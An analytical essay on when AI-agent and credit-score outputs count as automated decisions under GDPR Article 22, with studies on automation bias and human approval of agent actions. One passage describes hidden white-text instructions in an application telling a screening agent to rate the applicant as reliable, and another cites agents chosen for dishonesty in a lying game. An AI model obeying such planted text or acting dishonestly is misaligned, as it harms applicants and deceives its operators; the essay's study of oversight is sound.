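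In January 2025, the LG Nürnberg-Fürth adopted a still stricter reading in *Reine Scorewerterstellung und -weitergabe stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung dar* (2025). According to the judgment's headnote, a score counts as an automated decision only if the recipient relies on it exclusively or decisively *without* consulting further information. This is hard to reconcile with the Court of Justice's ruling. If a bank checks every applicant's income and then refuses everyone with a poor score, it has consulted further information, but the score has still decided those refusals.

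In OQ's own case, the Wiesbaden court took nearly the opposite view in its final judgment of 19 November 2025, seven years after her complaint. TeamBank had told the regulator that it requested a SCHUFA score for every application, but argued that the score was only one of many factors, along with income and existing debts. PPC Land reports that the court held the bank's reliance on the score to be sufficient, whether or not other factors also affected the outcome.

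The special scorecard counted against the bank's argument. It used TeamBank's own past defaults because EasyCredit attracted riskier borrowers than ordinary bank loans. Its predictions were more severe than SCHUFA's standard scores for banks. The court reasoned that a calculation tailored in this way necessarily carries substantial weight. That seems right, since a bank is unlikely to commission a scorecard and then disregard it. The court ordered the Hessian authority to take action against SCHUFA and gave permission to appeal.

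Austria's highest administrative court has since rejected one of the more generous approaches. In the case that the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) decided on 11 June, a mail-order company had checked a man's credit score in April 2019. Such a check could lead the company to automatically refuse to let a customer pay by invoice or in instalments, and the lower court held that this possibility entitled the man to an explanation. The credit agency objected that it should not have to explain itself merely because it might "somehow, somewhere, at some time" have contributed to an automated decision. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof agreed and annulled the judgment, because the lower court had never established that the company made any specific decision about the man. An abstract risk of the kind that the Leipzig court accepted would therefore not be enough in Austria.

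In October 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice made it easier for people who have been refused to show that a score played a part. It set aside rulings in four SCHUFA cases and sent the cases back to Dresden, according to n-tv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026). *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) explains that the court accepted a refusal soon after a score was delivered as sufficient evidence that the score had mattered. One claimant had received a table of scores in which his probability of paying ranged from 2.13% to 22.43% for enquiries by the same bank, with no explanation of the difference.

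The two courts addressed different gaps in the evidence, and their approaches are compatible. The Austrian court requires proof that a decision about the person exists, while the German court allows an inference about what caused it. But the fact that a refusal came soon after a score is weak evidence of how heavily the lender relied on that score. TeamBank requested a score for every application, so all its refusals came soon after a score, including those made for reasons unrelated to SCHUFA. The German rule helps applicants prove their case, but it doesn't define how much reliance is enough.

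The credit-scoring ruling does less for a person who wants to check a doubtful score before applying for anything. In the commentary *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("Transparency only when it hurts"), Hubrig (2026) saw the October rulings as a dangerous turn for the future and warned against dismissing them as outdated merely because SCHUFA is replacing its old scoring model.

### Germany's new scoring law

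An automated decision can be lawful if national law authorises it, and the Court of Justice left the Wiesbaden court to determine whether German law did so. The Wiesbaden judges doubted that Germany's existing provision on scoring, § 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act, was sufficient. It regulated the *use* of scores but not their creation, which the Court of Justice had just classed as the decision.

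Parliament replaced it with § 37a, in the Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (2026), which came into force on 20 November 2026. The new provision makes an exception to Article 22 for both creating and using probability values. It applies to credit agencies that estimate whether people can and will pay, and to anyone who predicts a person's behaviour to decide on a contract with that person.

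A score may not use someone's name, age, sex, address, payments into and out of their bank account, data from their use of social networks, or especially sensitive data such as health information. Any other data must be shown to be relevant using a scientifically recognised statistical method. People can contest a decision based on the score, give their side and have a human decide.

In the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), the committee that drafted these changes estimated the cost of such challenges. It expected about 20,000 a year, though it called that number very rough. It allowed fifteen minutes for each, including the time to collect the data and write a reply, which leaves little time to reconsider the case.

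Bitkom, the German digital industry's association, had complained in February that the draft did not provide the promised legal certainty. Bitkom (2026) objected most to the blanket ban on address and account data, which it thought would endanger established methods of preventing fraud. The committee answered part of this objection in its report, explaining that other anti-fraud measures, such as automated address matching in online shops, fall outside § 37a.

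Bitkom had a point about the central uncertainty, because the law does not define how much reliance on a score makes it a decision. The law also does not contain the rule the vzbv had asked for. The committee's report adds that the right to a human decision applies to decisions the particular controller took itself. An agency and a bank can therefore still argue about which of them decided.

Germany's data-protection authorities have made this argument less important for deciding which data a score may use. In the Datenschutzkonferenz's *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026), adopted on 26 November, they took the view that § 37a applies directly only to automated decisions, but that a company relying on its legitimate interests to justify scoring should consider the reasons behind the list of banned data whether or not the score serves such a decision. A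 bank that consults scores without drawing strongly on them would still have trouble justifying a score based on home addresses. The dispute over reliance still matters for the applicant's right to have a human decide.

### When staff adopt an agent's recommendation

None of these judgments concerned an AI agent, but their reasoning is not limited to credit. Noguera expects it to affect housing, insurance and employment, and Genicot thinks it matters wherever one organisation produces a score or profile and another uses it.

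Suppose the letting agency replaces its own agent with reports from a tenant-screening company. The screening company's agent reads each application, searches sources the company has chosen, and returns "accept" or "refuse" with a paragraph of reasons. The letting staff follow nearly every recommendation. This is very close to the SCHUFA case. The screening company determines what data to use and how, so it is a controller in its own right. A rejected applicant who asks the letting agency for an explanation will get at most that paragraph of reasons, and the screening company can say that it only gave advice. On the Court's reasoning, the recommendation would itself be an automated decision by the screening company, even though the letting staff approved it.

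The argument is stronger here than it was for SCHUFA in one way, because a bank that receives a score of 85.96% still has to choose a cut-off, whereas "refuse" leaves nothing to work out. It is weaker in another, because the agent gives reasons that the staff can check. If the agent reports that an applicant left her last flat owing two months' rent, someone can ring the landlord, but TeamBank's staff could not have checked a score of 85.96% that way. If the staff do make such calls and act on what they hear, they are probably not drawing strongly on the recommendation.

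The result is different if the supplier only hosts the agent, and the letting agency provides the applications and writes the prompts. The supplier is then normally a processor, and the recommendation belongs to the letting agency, much as if the agent ran on the agency's own computer. But influence over the criteria does not by itself move responsibility to the customer. TeamBank's data on past defaults went into the EasyCredit scorecard, and the Wiesbaden court still treated the resulting score as a decision that SCHUFA had to answer for.

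When the letting agency runs the agent itself, a single controller holds the application, the record of what the agent did and the refusal. The gap that concerned the Court arose where "three stakeholders are involved", so it does not exist here. The applicants also do not need the ruling if the assistant rubber-stamps the refusals, because those are already automated decisions.

The Court's holding requires a third party that receives the score, so it does not cover an agent's recommendation used within one organisation. A lawyer for the applicants might still use the ruling to argue that such a recommendation is the real decision whenever staff follow it in almost all cases. The lawyer could point out that the Court had reached its conclusion by paragraph 50, before it mentioned the gap, and said only that the rule's context and purpose "corroborated" it.

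Counting how often the assistant agrees with the agent also has a practical flaw, which it shares with a fixed overturn rate. A careful reviewer of a very accurate agent would agree with it often, and so would seem to draw strongly on it.

The Wiesbaden court's observation about otherwise worthwhile loans suggests solving this by looking only at the cases where the file gave her a good reason to disagree. Suppose the agent overlooked ten years of punctual rent payments that were plainly in the application. The recommendation decided the case if she sent the refusal anyway, but not if she noticed the payments and offered the flat. For an agent used in-house, the same evidence would show whether she had actually reviewed the recommendation or merely approved it.

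§ 37a is open to businesses other than credit agencies, but it would probably not help a German letting agency that uses an AI agent to screen tenants. A scoring formula can exclude names and addresses by having no input for them, but an agent that reads a whole rental application processes both, along with any attached bank statements. The agency would have to remove all this first. It would also have to show that the remaining data were relevant under a recognised statistical method, which is difficult when the method is a language model instructed to refuse people who are likely to fall behind on the rent. And if the agent returns only the word "refuse", it may not have produced a probability value, in which case the prohibition could still apply because the exception would not.

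## How far people follow a machine's advice

The law gives weight to the letting assistant's review only if she could have changed the outcome. The most sensible reading of this condition is that she would have stopped a refusal if the file had given her a reason to. Two large experiments on hiring and lending tested whether people in her position do this, with very different results. In one, people copied a machine's bias almost exactly, and in the other, they gave a machine's advice little weight even when it was good.

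### Two experiments with biased advice

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people in the United States to choose candidates for job interviews. Participants had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and pick three people. Four of the résumés were about equally good. Two of these belonged to white candidates and two to Black, Asian or Hispanic candidates, depending on the participant's study group. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified. Everyone did the task once without advice and then three times with simulated recommendations.

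Without advice, participants had a 49% chance of choosing mostly white candidates for well-paid jobs. Neutral recommendations made no real difference. The chance rose to 90% when the AI recommended only the white candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended only the others. When the AI's bias was milder, favouring white candidates about 74% of the time, participants favoured them 75% of the time.

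The four good résumés were so similar that nobody who followed the AI ended up with a worse candidate. Participants had no reason to disagree based on any single file, and some may have used the recommendation to break a tie, which is still discrimination if it always favours one race. But the experiment is better evidence of whether reviewers resist a pattern of biased recommendations than of whether they would notice that an agent had misread a bank statement. The participants were also online volunteers who received $8.65 regardless of their choices, although those with hiring experience did no better.

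The other experiment came from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each chose twelve times between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier completed a timed addition task and decided how much of a loan to repay. The researchers therefore knew each applicant's results, and paid each professional according to those of one applicant the professional had chosen.

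One group of 460 professionals received no advice. A second group of 474 saw recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. A third group of 477 saw recommendations from a model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told this third group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

Gaudeul and colleagues found that the professionals followed the AI's advice in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased. That is only slightly more than the 50% agreement expected from choosing between two applicants at random. Most of the professionals would have earned significantly more by always following either model's recommendations.

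But their reluctance did not protect the applicants. Professionals without advice tended to favour women. This tendency disappeared with the fair model, and with the discriminatory model professionals tended to favour men. The discriminatory model also made them less likely to choose Italians. Even a weak influence can change who gets hired if it always pushes in the same direction. This explains why the Commission's summaries can seem to contradict each other. EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight may even perpetuate discrimination.

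Several things could explain the different results of the two experiments. The Commission's professionals had money at stake, saw applicants who differed in age, education and income, and had written down which characteristics they preferred before seeing any advice. The American participants had four minutes and almost nothing to distinguish the good candidates. Neither study varied these conditions one at a time, so it is unclear which mattered most. Still, the letting assistant would probably follow the agent most closely when two applicants look much the same to her.

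### How often users approve what an agent asks to do

Most of the data on agents come from programming, where an agent may ask for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Users of Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, approve 97% of these requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But they reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes.

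A plan sets out in one place what the agent intends to do, while permission requests arrive by the dozen, each for a single command. Users also seem to regard planning as their own job. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions, using a language model to work out who had made each decision. People made roughly 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. A letting manager with the same habits might read the agent's plan carefully and then approve every database search without checking it, even though a badly worded search could determine who gets a flat.

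By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about a type of command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people let an AI agent approve all its own actions more often as they gained experience, from roughly 20% of sessions among users with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% by about 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newcomers, where a turn is one stretch of work between a user's messages. Anthropic interprets this as users still overseeing the agent, but by watching and stepping in instead of approving every step.

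That is plausible, but not all the interruptions are corrections. In 32% of them the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users wanted to do the next step themselves. Stepping in also works only if the action can be undone. Anthropic estimated that just 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The letting agent's refusals are this kind of action, so an assistant who watches and interrupts may be too late.

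Even careful people approve some of an agent's actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use programming agents (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't. The sample was not representative, and the survey relied on self-reports, though people seldom exaggerate their own carelessness.

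Ordinary users approve 97% of permission requests, but that rate doesn't show how many of them looked at the command, because most commands are safe. Anthropic therefore ran a test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests, which is barely above the 3% of all requests that ordinary users refuse.

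Anthropic had a reason to publish this result, because it was replacing users' approvals with an automated check. The testers also had less to lose than real developers, because they weren't working on their own projects. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. The artificial stakes could help explain the low average, but they explain the decline over a session less well, because they were artificial throughout.

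### Why people go along with the machine

Automation bias is only one reason people follow a machine's advice. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) treat it as a tendency with technical, psychological, social and normative causes, which can affect each other. They also warn that it is hard to prove in a particular case, because there is often no agreed right answer to compare the decision with. Some of the other reasons would affect even a person who trusted the machine no more than it deserved, and they call for different remedies.

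People follow a machine's advice even when they think it is bad, which is the clearest sign that its influence is psychological. In the American hiring experiment, participants who rated the AI's recommendations as poor still changed their choices. When it recommended only non-white candidates for well-paid jobs, these participants were 44.6% less likely to prefer white candidates than when they had no advice. Simply warning reviewers that the machine may be wrong might therefore achieve little.

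Practice and explanations don't reliably help people reject bad advice. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine (*AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*) described an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations, even after several rounds of interaction and an explanation of how it worked. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which explanations made people more willing to accept a model's answer, whether or not it was correct.

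People can perform worse when the machine advising them is better. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of recruiters at the company Jobindex, describes earlier research on recruiters "falling asleep at the wheel". In that research, experienced recruiters benefited from a lower-quality AI but performed worse than inexperienced recruiters when given a higher-quality one. If the letting agency upgrades its AI agent, the agency may have to check its assistant's work more often.

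Time pressure is a separate problem, because even someone who distrusts the agent can't read a file in four seconds. Evidence of its effect is limited. Wilson and colleagues allowed about a minute for each qualified candidate, to match real recruitment, but they had no group with more time, so it is unclear how much of the 90% was due to time pressure. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. In Anthropic's test, people became less vigilant as the number of requests grew. If the number of decisions wears people down, a shorter queue would help the assistant more than a longer deadline for the same queue.

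A reviewer may also have nothing to check the machine against. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and computer files. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent approve its own actions, and in 31, the approval request lacked information the user needed (some reports fell into both groups). In one of the 31, the agent asked to run a setup script, which looked routine, but approving the request allowed whatever code the script contained.

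The Commission's experiment had a subtler form of the same problem, because the researchers deliberately gave the models only information that the professionals also saw. The professionals could weigh this information differently, but they never knew anything the models did not. Many real reviewers know more than the model or could find out more. In interviews, the professionals said their main contribution was considering an applicant's particular situation. An assistant who sees only the agent's summary of each application cannot do this.

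Finally, disagreeing with the system can have consequences for the employee. The 13 professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed saw themselves as representing their employer and were not willing to challenge its guidelines. They asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. An employee who thinks like this could notice that a refusal is wrong and send it anyway, which would look like automation bias in the records. Better training in spotting errors would not help her, because she had already seen the mistake. The Polish employment offices seem to have had this problem, since staff there feared punishment for correcting the algorithm.

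Social pressure can also discourage people from relying on a machine's advice. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) studies workers who worry about how others will see them if they rely on AI, since those opinions can affect hiring, promotion and layoffs. A manager who wants honest reviews of a machine's advice has to make it safe for workers to agree or disagree with it.

### Rejecting good advice, and designs that might help

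Reviewers who often overrule the machine aren't necessarily better than those who rarely do. The professionals in the Commission's experiment rejected advice that would have earned them more. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* describes earlier research in which recruiters trusted recommendations from human experts more than those from an AI. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of research on AI in recruitment, cites a 2018 study by Hoffman and colleagues of 15 service-sector firms, in which higher rates of exceptions by managers were associated with worse hires on average. The review cautions that this does not mean less human discretion is better everywhere.

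Human review can work, because people sometimes respond sensibly to a machine's errors. In the user study behind *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), participants became less willing to give an agent permissions after it made mistakes, although they still granted too many. The Parliament Magazine also mentions child welfare experts who corrected an algorithm's erroneous advice.

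The Dutch authority suggests that reviewers decide some cases before they see the algorithm's answer. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, workers doing an image task made an initial choice and then saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 85% of the time. This order helps distinguish people who follow the advice from people who already agreed with it, while an agreement rate counts both together. If the letting assistant wrote "refuse" before she saw that the agent had also recommended refusal, she agreed with the agent but did not follow it.

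The researchers chose this order to measure how often workers adopted the advice, so their results don't establish that the order leads to better decisions. The Commission's experiment doesn't establish this either, because the professionals in all three groups recorded their preferences first. An assistant who must judge every application before seeing the agent's answer also spends as long on each one as if the agency had no agent.

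Wilson and colleagues measured a gain from another design, in which some participants took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status before choosing candidates. This raised the selection of candidates who went against the usual stereotypes by up to 13%. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was. Participants did everything in one sitting of about 25 minutes, so nobody knows whether the effect lasts. Even the largest increase is small beside the effect of the advice itself, which moved choices by about 40 percentage points.

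Sargeant and colleagues compare two designs for software used when a model's prediction is uncertain. The software can hide the prediction, leaving the person to decide alone, or show it with a warning. They argue that showing the warning is safer under British discrimination law. Predictions tend to be less certain for groups that are rare in the model's data, so hiding uncertain predictions would send more people from those groups into a slower and less consistent process. They describe the benefit to the quality of decisions as uncertain, though.

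### What 98% agreement can mean

Suppose the letting agency's records show that the assistant agreed with the agent on 980 of 1,000 applications. Two very different assistants could produce that figure.

Suppose the agent misread the file in 20 of the 1,000 cases. A careful assistant catches 18 of these mistakes and wrongly reverses two correct recommendations, so she makes 20 reversals and agrees with the agent 98% of the time. Another assistant reads nothing but reverses one recommendation in fifty at random, because never disagreeing would look suspicious. She also makes 20 reversals, so her agreement rate is the same.

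The careful assistant leaves four applicants with wrong outcomes, because she misses two of the agent's mistakes and adds two of her own. The other assistant will, on average, correct 0.4 mistakes and overturn 19.6 correct recommendations, which leaves about 39 applicants with wrong outcomes. The agency would have done better to let the agent work alone than to rely on the other assistant.

In general, if the agent is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and the reviewer reverses a share *h* of its wrong recommendations and a share *f* of its correct ones, then

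agreement rate = 1 − [*e* × *h* + (1 − *e*) × *f*].

The records contain only the left-hand side. The quality of the review depends on *h* and *f*, and many combinations of the two produce 98%.

The planted errors that the Dutch authority suggested measure *h* directly. The agency takes 20 applications and alters the agent's recommendation in each so that it plainly contradicts the file, for instance by citing rent arrears that belong to a different applicant with the same surname. It mixes these applications into the ordinary queue and holds back the emails so that no real applicant receives a false refusal. If the careful assistant finds planted errors as reliably as she finds the agent's own mistakes, she should catch about 18. The assistant who reverses at random will probably catch none, and has less than a 1% chance of catching three or more.

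| | Careful assistant | Assistant who reads nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations reversed, out of 1,000 | 20 | 20 |
| Agreement with the agent | 98% | 98% |
| Agent's own 20 mistakes caught | 18 | 0.4 on average |
| Wrong outcomes remaining | 4 | about 39 |
| Planted mistakes caught, out of 20 | about 18 | 0.4 on average |

The agency also needs to measure *f*, since an assistant who reversed everything would catch all 20 planted errors. It can include some applications on which the agent is clearly right and count how many of those she reverses. It should spread the planted errors across the whole working day. Anthropic's testers did much worse after 50 requests, so a test in the first ten minutes would overstate how well the assistant does over the day.

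This method avoids the problem Laux and Ruschemeier raise, the lack of a right answer to check decisions against. Although the agency will never find out whether an applicant it refused would have fallen behind on the rent, it can be certain that the arrears in her file belong to somebody else.

But planted errors of this kind would not have exposed the problem in the American hiring experiment, where the recommendations were biased but each recommended candidate was qualified. To test for such bias, the agency would have to plant pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent origin, and have the agent prefer the same group every time. An assistant who checked each file separately might find nothing wrong with any of them.

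## Where a person's instructions enter an agent's decision

The letting assistant reviews refusals that the agent has already drafted. Her manager influenced those refusals by writing the prompt before the agent opened any files. Other people influenced them even earlier, and some of them may never have heard of the letting agency or its applicants.

### From choosing the system to sending the email

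Suppose one of the applicants is a freelance translator whose income varies. She averaged €2,100 a month over the last three months, but €3,100 a month over the last year. The flat costs €900 a month.

The agency first influenced her application when it chose an agent. If the model is bad at reading freelancers' invoices, it will be bad at reading hers, whatever the manager types. Choosing an agent can also be a way of asking for a result. A supplementary experiment in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) let people pick an agent after seeing its past reports in a game that rewarded lying. They didn't have to write an instruction to cheat. People preferred dishonest agents, and they were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human.

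The next instructions are in the system prompt. If someone in the agency's IT team wrote "use the average income of the last three months", the translator appears unable to afford the flat, but with "twelve months" she appears able to afford it comfortably. The manager may not know that this instruction exists.

Somebody also had to decide what the agent may do and look at. The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks* gives the example of an agent that can buy things up to a certain amount and must ask before spending more. An organisation can also restrict an agent to particular internal records for a particular task. The letting agency could let its agent send viewing invitations but hold every refusal for approval. The AEPD recommends this kind of checkpoint before irreversible actions, including sending messages, and whenever an agent does something unusual, such as choosing a delivery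 route twice as long as the median.

A person's instructions can also enter the decision through a numerical threshold. If the agent refuses applicants whose estimated risk of arrears is above a cut-off, lowering that cut-off from 20% to 10% might double the number of refusals, even if the manager's prompt stays the same.

The manager types her instructions only after all this, and she can step in again while the agent is working. Suppose she opens a nurse's file halfway through, sees that the agent has ignored the nurse's regular overtime, and tells it to count overtime from now on. She has considered the nurse's case, but for later applicants her correction is just another general rule. It doesn't help earlier applicants unless the agent goes back to them. It could also affect next month's applicants, because some agents keep a long-term memory and adjust to their users' reactions. Finally,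 the manager or her assistant may approve the refusals, which helps the applicants only if the review is genuine.

According to the AEPD, an agent's operations on personal data can originate in its design, its configuration or user prompts. The controller influences the design at least by choosing the system. Configuration covers administrators' prompts and scheduled runs, so if the manager sets her sentence to run every Monday, it becomes part of the configuration. By spring, the agent may be using it to refuse people who had no plans to move when she wrote it.

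Organisations can shift influence from one of these places to another. The AEPD suggests that they set the main steps of a task themselves and let the agent work out the details, as a law firm might set the stages of a court case. It also recommends a standard procedure for writing prompts, with predefined fields for things like validation criteria and the choice of tools. A manager who fills in such a form has less freedom than one who writes a prompt from scratch, and the form's designer has set more of the criterion.

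Applicants can also give the agent instructions. The AEPD warns that a PDF, an email or a web page can contain text invisible to people that a language model treats as a command. An applicant could hide a line in white letters telling the agent to rate her as reliable. If this works, the applicant has determined the result without anyone at the agency knowing.

### Five ways to instruct the agent

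Suppose the agency has 200 applications, and the manager could deal with them in five ways. In each, the agent emails the refusals. The effect on the applicants is probably serious enough for Article 22. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, an online legal commentary, explains that refusing someone a contract can have such an effect if the contract covers a basic need or the person has no reasonable alternative.

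| What the manager does | Who set the aim | Who set the criterion | Who settled each result | Automated decision in the EU? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Refuse application 17, she has no guarantor." | Manager | Manager | Manager | Probably not |
| "Refuse everyone earning under three times the rent." | Manager | Manager, with gaps for the agent to fill | Agent, by applying the rule | Disputed, but probably yes |
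| "Refuse those likely to fall behind." | Manager | Mostly the agent | Agent | Almost certainly |
| "Deal with the applications." | Manager, in outline only | Agent, or whoever wrote the system prompt | Agent | Almost certainly, for the refusals |
| "Refuse those likely to fall behind", then approves 190 refusals in six minutes | Manager | Mostly the agent | Agent | Almost certainly |

With application 17, the manager has picked the person and the reason, and the agent only has to write the email. If she learned from the application itself that the applicant had no guarantor, the decision is hers, even if it is harsh or careless, because Article 22 is about who decides, not how well they decide. But she may have relied on the agent's summary, and the prompt would look the same in the records. If the agent had misread the file and missed the guarantor's letter on page six, she has only repeated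 the agent's finding back to it. Her position is then like that of a reviewer who approves a recommendation, and the decision might be automated.

"Refuse those likely to fall behind" specifies what to predict but not what evidence to use. The agent could look at gaps in employment, the number of previous addresses or the spelling in the covering letter. The ICO points out that traditional programmers have to set out the steps in detail, whereas people can give a language model a much less specific description of a task, which the agent may then misinterpret. The manager would have to ask the agent before telling the translator why she was refused.

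Recruiters often specify more than this manager does. In the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, part of its report on recruitment, recruiters weighted the qualities they wanted, such as being adaptable or resourceful, and software scored the candidates accordingly. The ICO concluded that designing and configuring the scoring did not by itself amount to meaningful human involvement in the results.

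"Deal with the applications" leaves even the aim open. The agent might refuse people, invite them to viewings or ask them for more documents. The ICO warns that organisations using agents may set their purposes too broadly so as to leave room for open-ended tasks. The law firm Bristows points out that a controller has to inform people, find a legal basis and assess the risks before it starts using their data, which is difficult if it has left the agent to work out what to do. Bristows suggests that there may have to be limits on what an agent can do where the controller could not meet these duties in advance.

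A short prompt does not always mean that the agent set the criterion. If the agency's system prompt contains two pages of letting policy, "deal with the applications" means "apply the policy". In that case, someone in the organisation set the criterion, possibly in more detail than the manager would have, and the manager decided little more than when the agent started.

When the letting manager approves 190 refusals in six minutes, she spends an average of 1.9 seconds on each. The ICO describes a recruiting manager who only glances at candidates the software has marked red before rejecting them, and it treats those rejections as solely automated. If the letting manager spent five of her six minutes on one file, that applicant may have had a human decision, but she had only one minute for the other 189.

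The total should also have made her suspicious, because the agent has told her that 95% of her applicants are likely to miss the rent, which would be an extraordinarily high share. A manager who was thinking about the refusals, even only as a group, would have asked what the agent was counting as a sign of risk.

The manager's prompt and her approval do not amount to real involvement, either separately or together, because she didn't consider the translator at either point. Under Helbing's two conditions, the automated chain is broken only if the person handling the case has room to make a decision of their own and uses it. The manager had that room when she approved the refusals, since she could have stopped each one, but she did not use it. She exercised some judgement when she chose the aim and wrote the prompt, but she wasn't handling anybody's case then.

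### Is a simple rule already the decision?

The income rule is the difficult one. With a rent of €900, it requires the agent to refuse everyone who earns less than €2,700 a month. The manager has never looked at the applicants, but she has left the agent very little to decide.

The ICO's payment-card example supports treating this as a human decision, because comparing an income with €2,700 looks much like checking whether a shop accepts a card. If the manager gave the rule to an assistant with a calculator, most people would say the manager had decided who was refused, and it seems to make no difference that the assistant is human. The ICO also describes solely automated decisions as those that "don't reflect real human control over the end result". Someone who dictates an exact rule arguably has more control over the result than a reviewer who skims a finished list.

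A fixed rule also helps applicants because it treats them all alike and lets the agency explain a refusal in one sentence. If the agency refused an applicant because it had the wrong figure for her income, she can show the mistake. She can't do that when the refusal is based on an agent's general impression of her file.

The opposing argument starts from Helbing's view that a system making only simple if-then decisions, like a cash machine or a billing program, can still make automated decisions under Article 22. According to Helbing, the prohibition depends on the absence of a person from the decision, regardless of the system's complexity. The ICO partly agrees. Its *What is ADM?* (2026) states that automated decision-making doesn't need complex algorithms or AI.

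The two positions are closer than the examples suggest. The ICO requires an evaluation or analysis of personal information, and Helbing also requires at least some evaluation of the person. In Helbing's example, a door that only checks whether a fingerprint matches does not meet this requirement. Both would therefore exclude pure matching, and their disagreement about the income rule is about who does the evaluating. The agency uses income to judge whether a tenant can afford the flat, which is an evaluation of the person. One could say that the manager made this evaluation when she decided that three times the rent was enough, or that she evaluated nobody, because she did not yet know who the applicants were or what they earned.

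Helbing's commentary supports the second answer. A decision has to concern an individual case, so an abstract general rule is not a decision. When the manager typed her sentence, there was no decision about the translator yet. The decision arose when the agent compared the translator's income with the threshold, and no person was involved at that moment.

German administrative law supports the same conclusion. Helbing explains that German authorities may issue fully automated decisions only where the law leaves them no discretion and no room for appraisal. Parliament treated the application of such rigid rules as fully automated, even though people wrote the rules, and permitted it. National law cannot settle what the GDPR means, but this example shows that the absence of discretion can be a reason to allow automated decisions without being a reason to deny that they are automated.

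The GDPR's own example, the automatic refusal of an online credit application, is even more persuasive. A lender that refuses people automatically will often use a cut-off that an employee chose. If choosing the cut-off made every refusal a human decision, the example would cover very few refusals, and the exceptions in Article 22 for contracts, legislation and consent would be needed much less often.

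People who write rules do not foresee every exception. A retired applicant might have a pension of €1,800 and savings of €300,000. The rule excludes him, but almost any letting manager who read his file would want him as a tenant. If the refusal counts as the manager's own decision, Article 22 gives him no right to have her read his file.

The comparison with a card machine also works only if there is nothing to interpret, which is rarely true of income. Suppose 120 of the 200 applicants have one salary and a clear payslip, and the other 80 are freelancers, couples applying together, or people with bonuses, overtime or benefits. The manager's rule settles the outcome for the first group, but for the second the agent has to decide what to count as income and over what period, and whether the translator passes depends on the answer. The manager therefore decided at most 120 of the cases. She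 could reduce the other 80 by adding definitions to her prompt, but only for difficulties she foresaw.

The ICO has not fully resolved this either. In its recruitment report, it explains that configuring a system is not enough, then acknowledges that employers may sometimes use algorithms to filter candidates by "predetermined and specific criteria". It doesn't say whether such filtering falls outside the rules.

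An agency in the EU should be careful about relying on the British example. Bristows explains that the UK now prohibits solely automated decisions only when they use sensitive data such as health information, although people can still challenge other automated decisions and ask for a human review. The ICO describes this as a change from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*. The guidance is also a draft from March 2026, and Edwin Coe expected the final version later that year, according to its *AI and Recruitment*. The arguments for treating the income refusals as automated are stronger in the EU, particularly for the 80 applicants whose income the agent had to interpret.

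### When a prompt could count as human involvement

The ICO discounts the people who design a system because they work long before anyone makes a real decision and so cannot directly alter a specific outcome. This reason does not fit the letting manager very well. She typed her prompt with 200 applications in her inbox. She could have opened any of them, and changing a few words in the prompt would have changed who was refused that afternoon.

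But being present when the decision is made isn't enough. The ICO also discounts someone who only enters the data for a system to process, even though that person may be at the keyboard at that moment. Its criteria for meaningful involvement include assessing the decision and taking into account the data behind it. The manager can do neither, because the decision doesn't exist yet and she hasn't read the data.

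Suppose instead that she reads all 200 files first, finds that application 88 is the only one from a student, decides that she does not want this student, and types "refuse students". Although the instruction is worded as a general rule, it is in substance a decision about one person whose file she has read, and the agent's search for students is a formality. A manager who typed the same words without reading any files would be giving an instruction about strangers.

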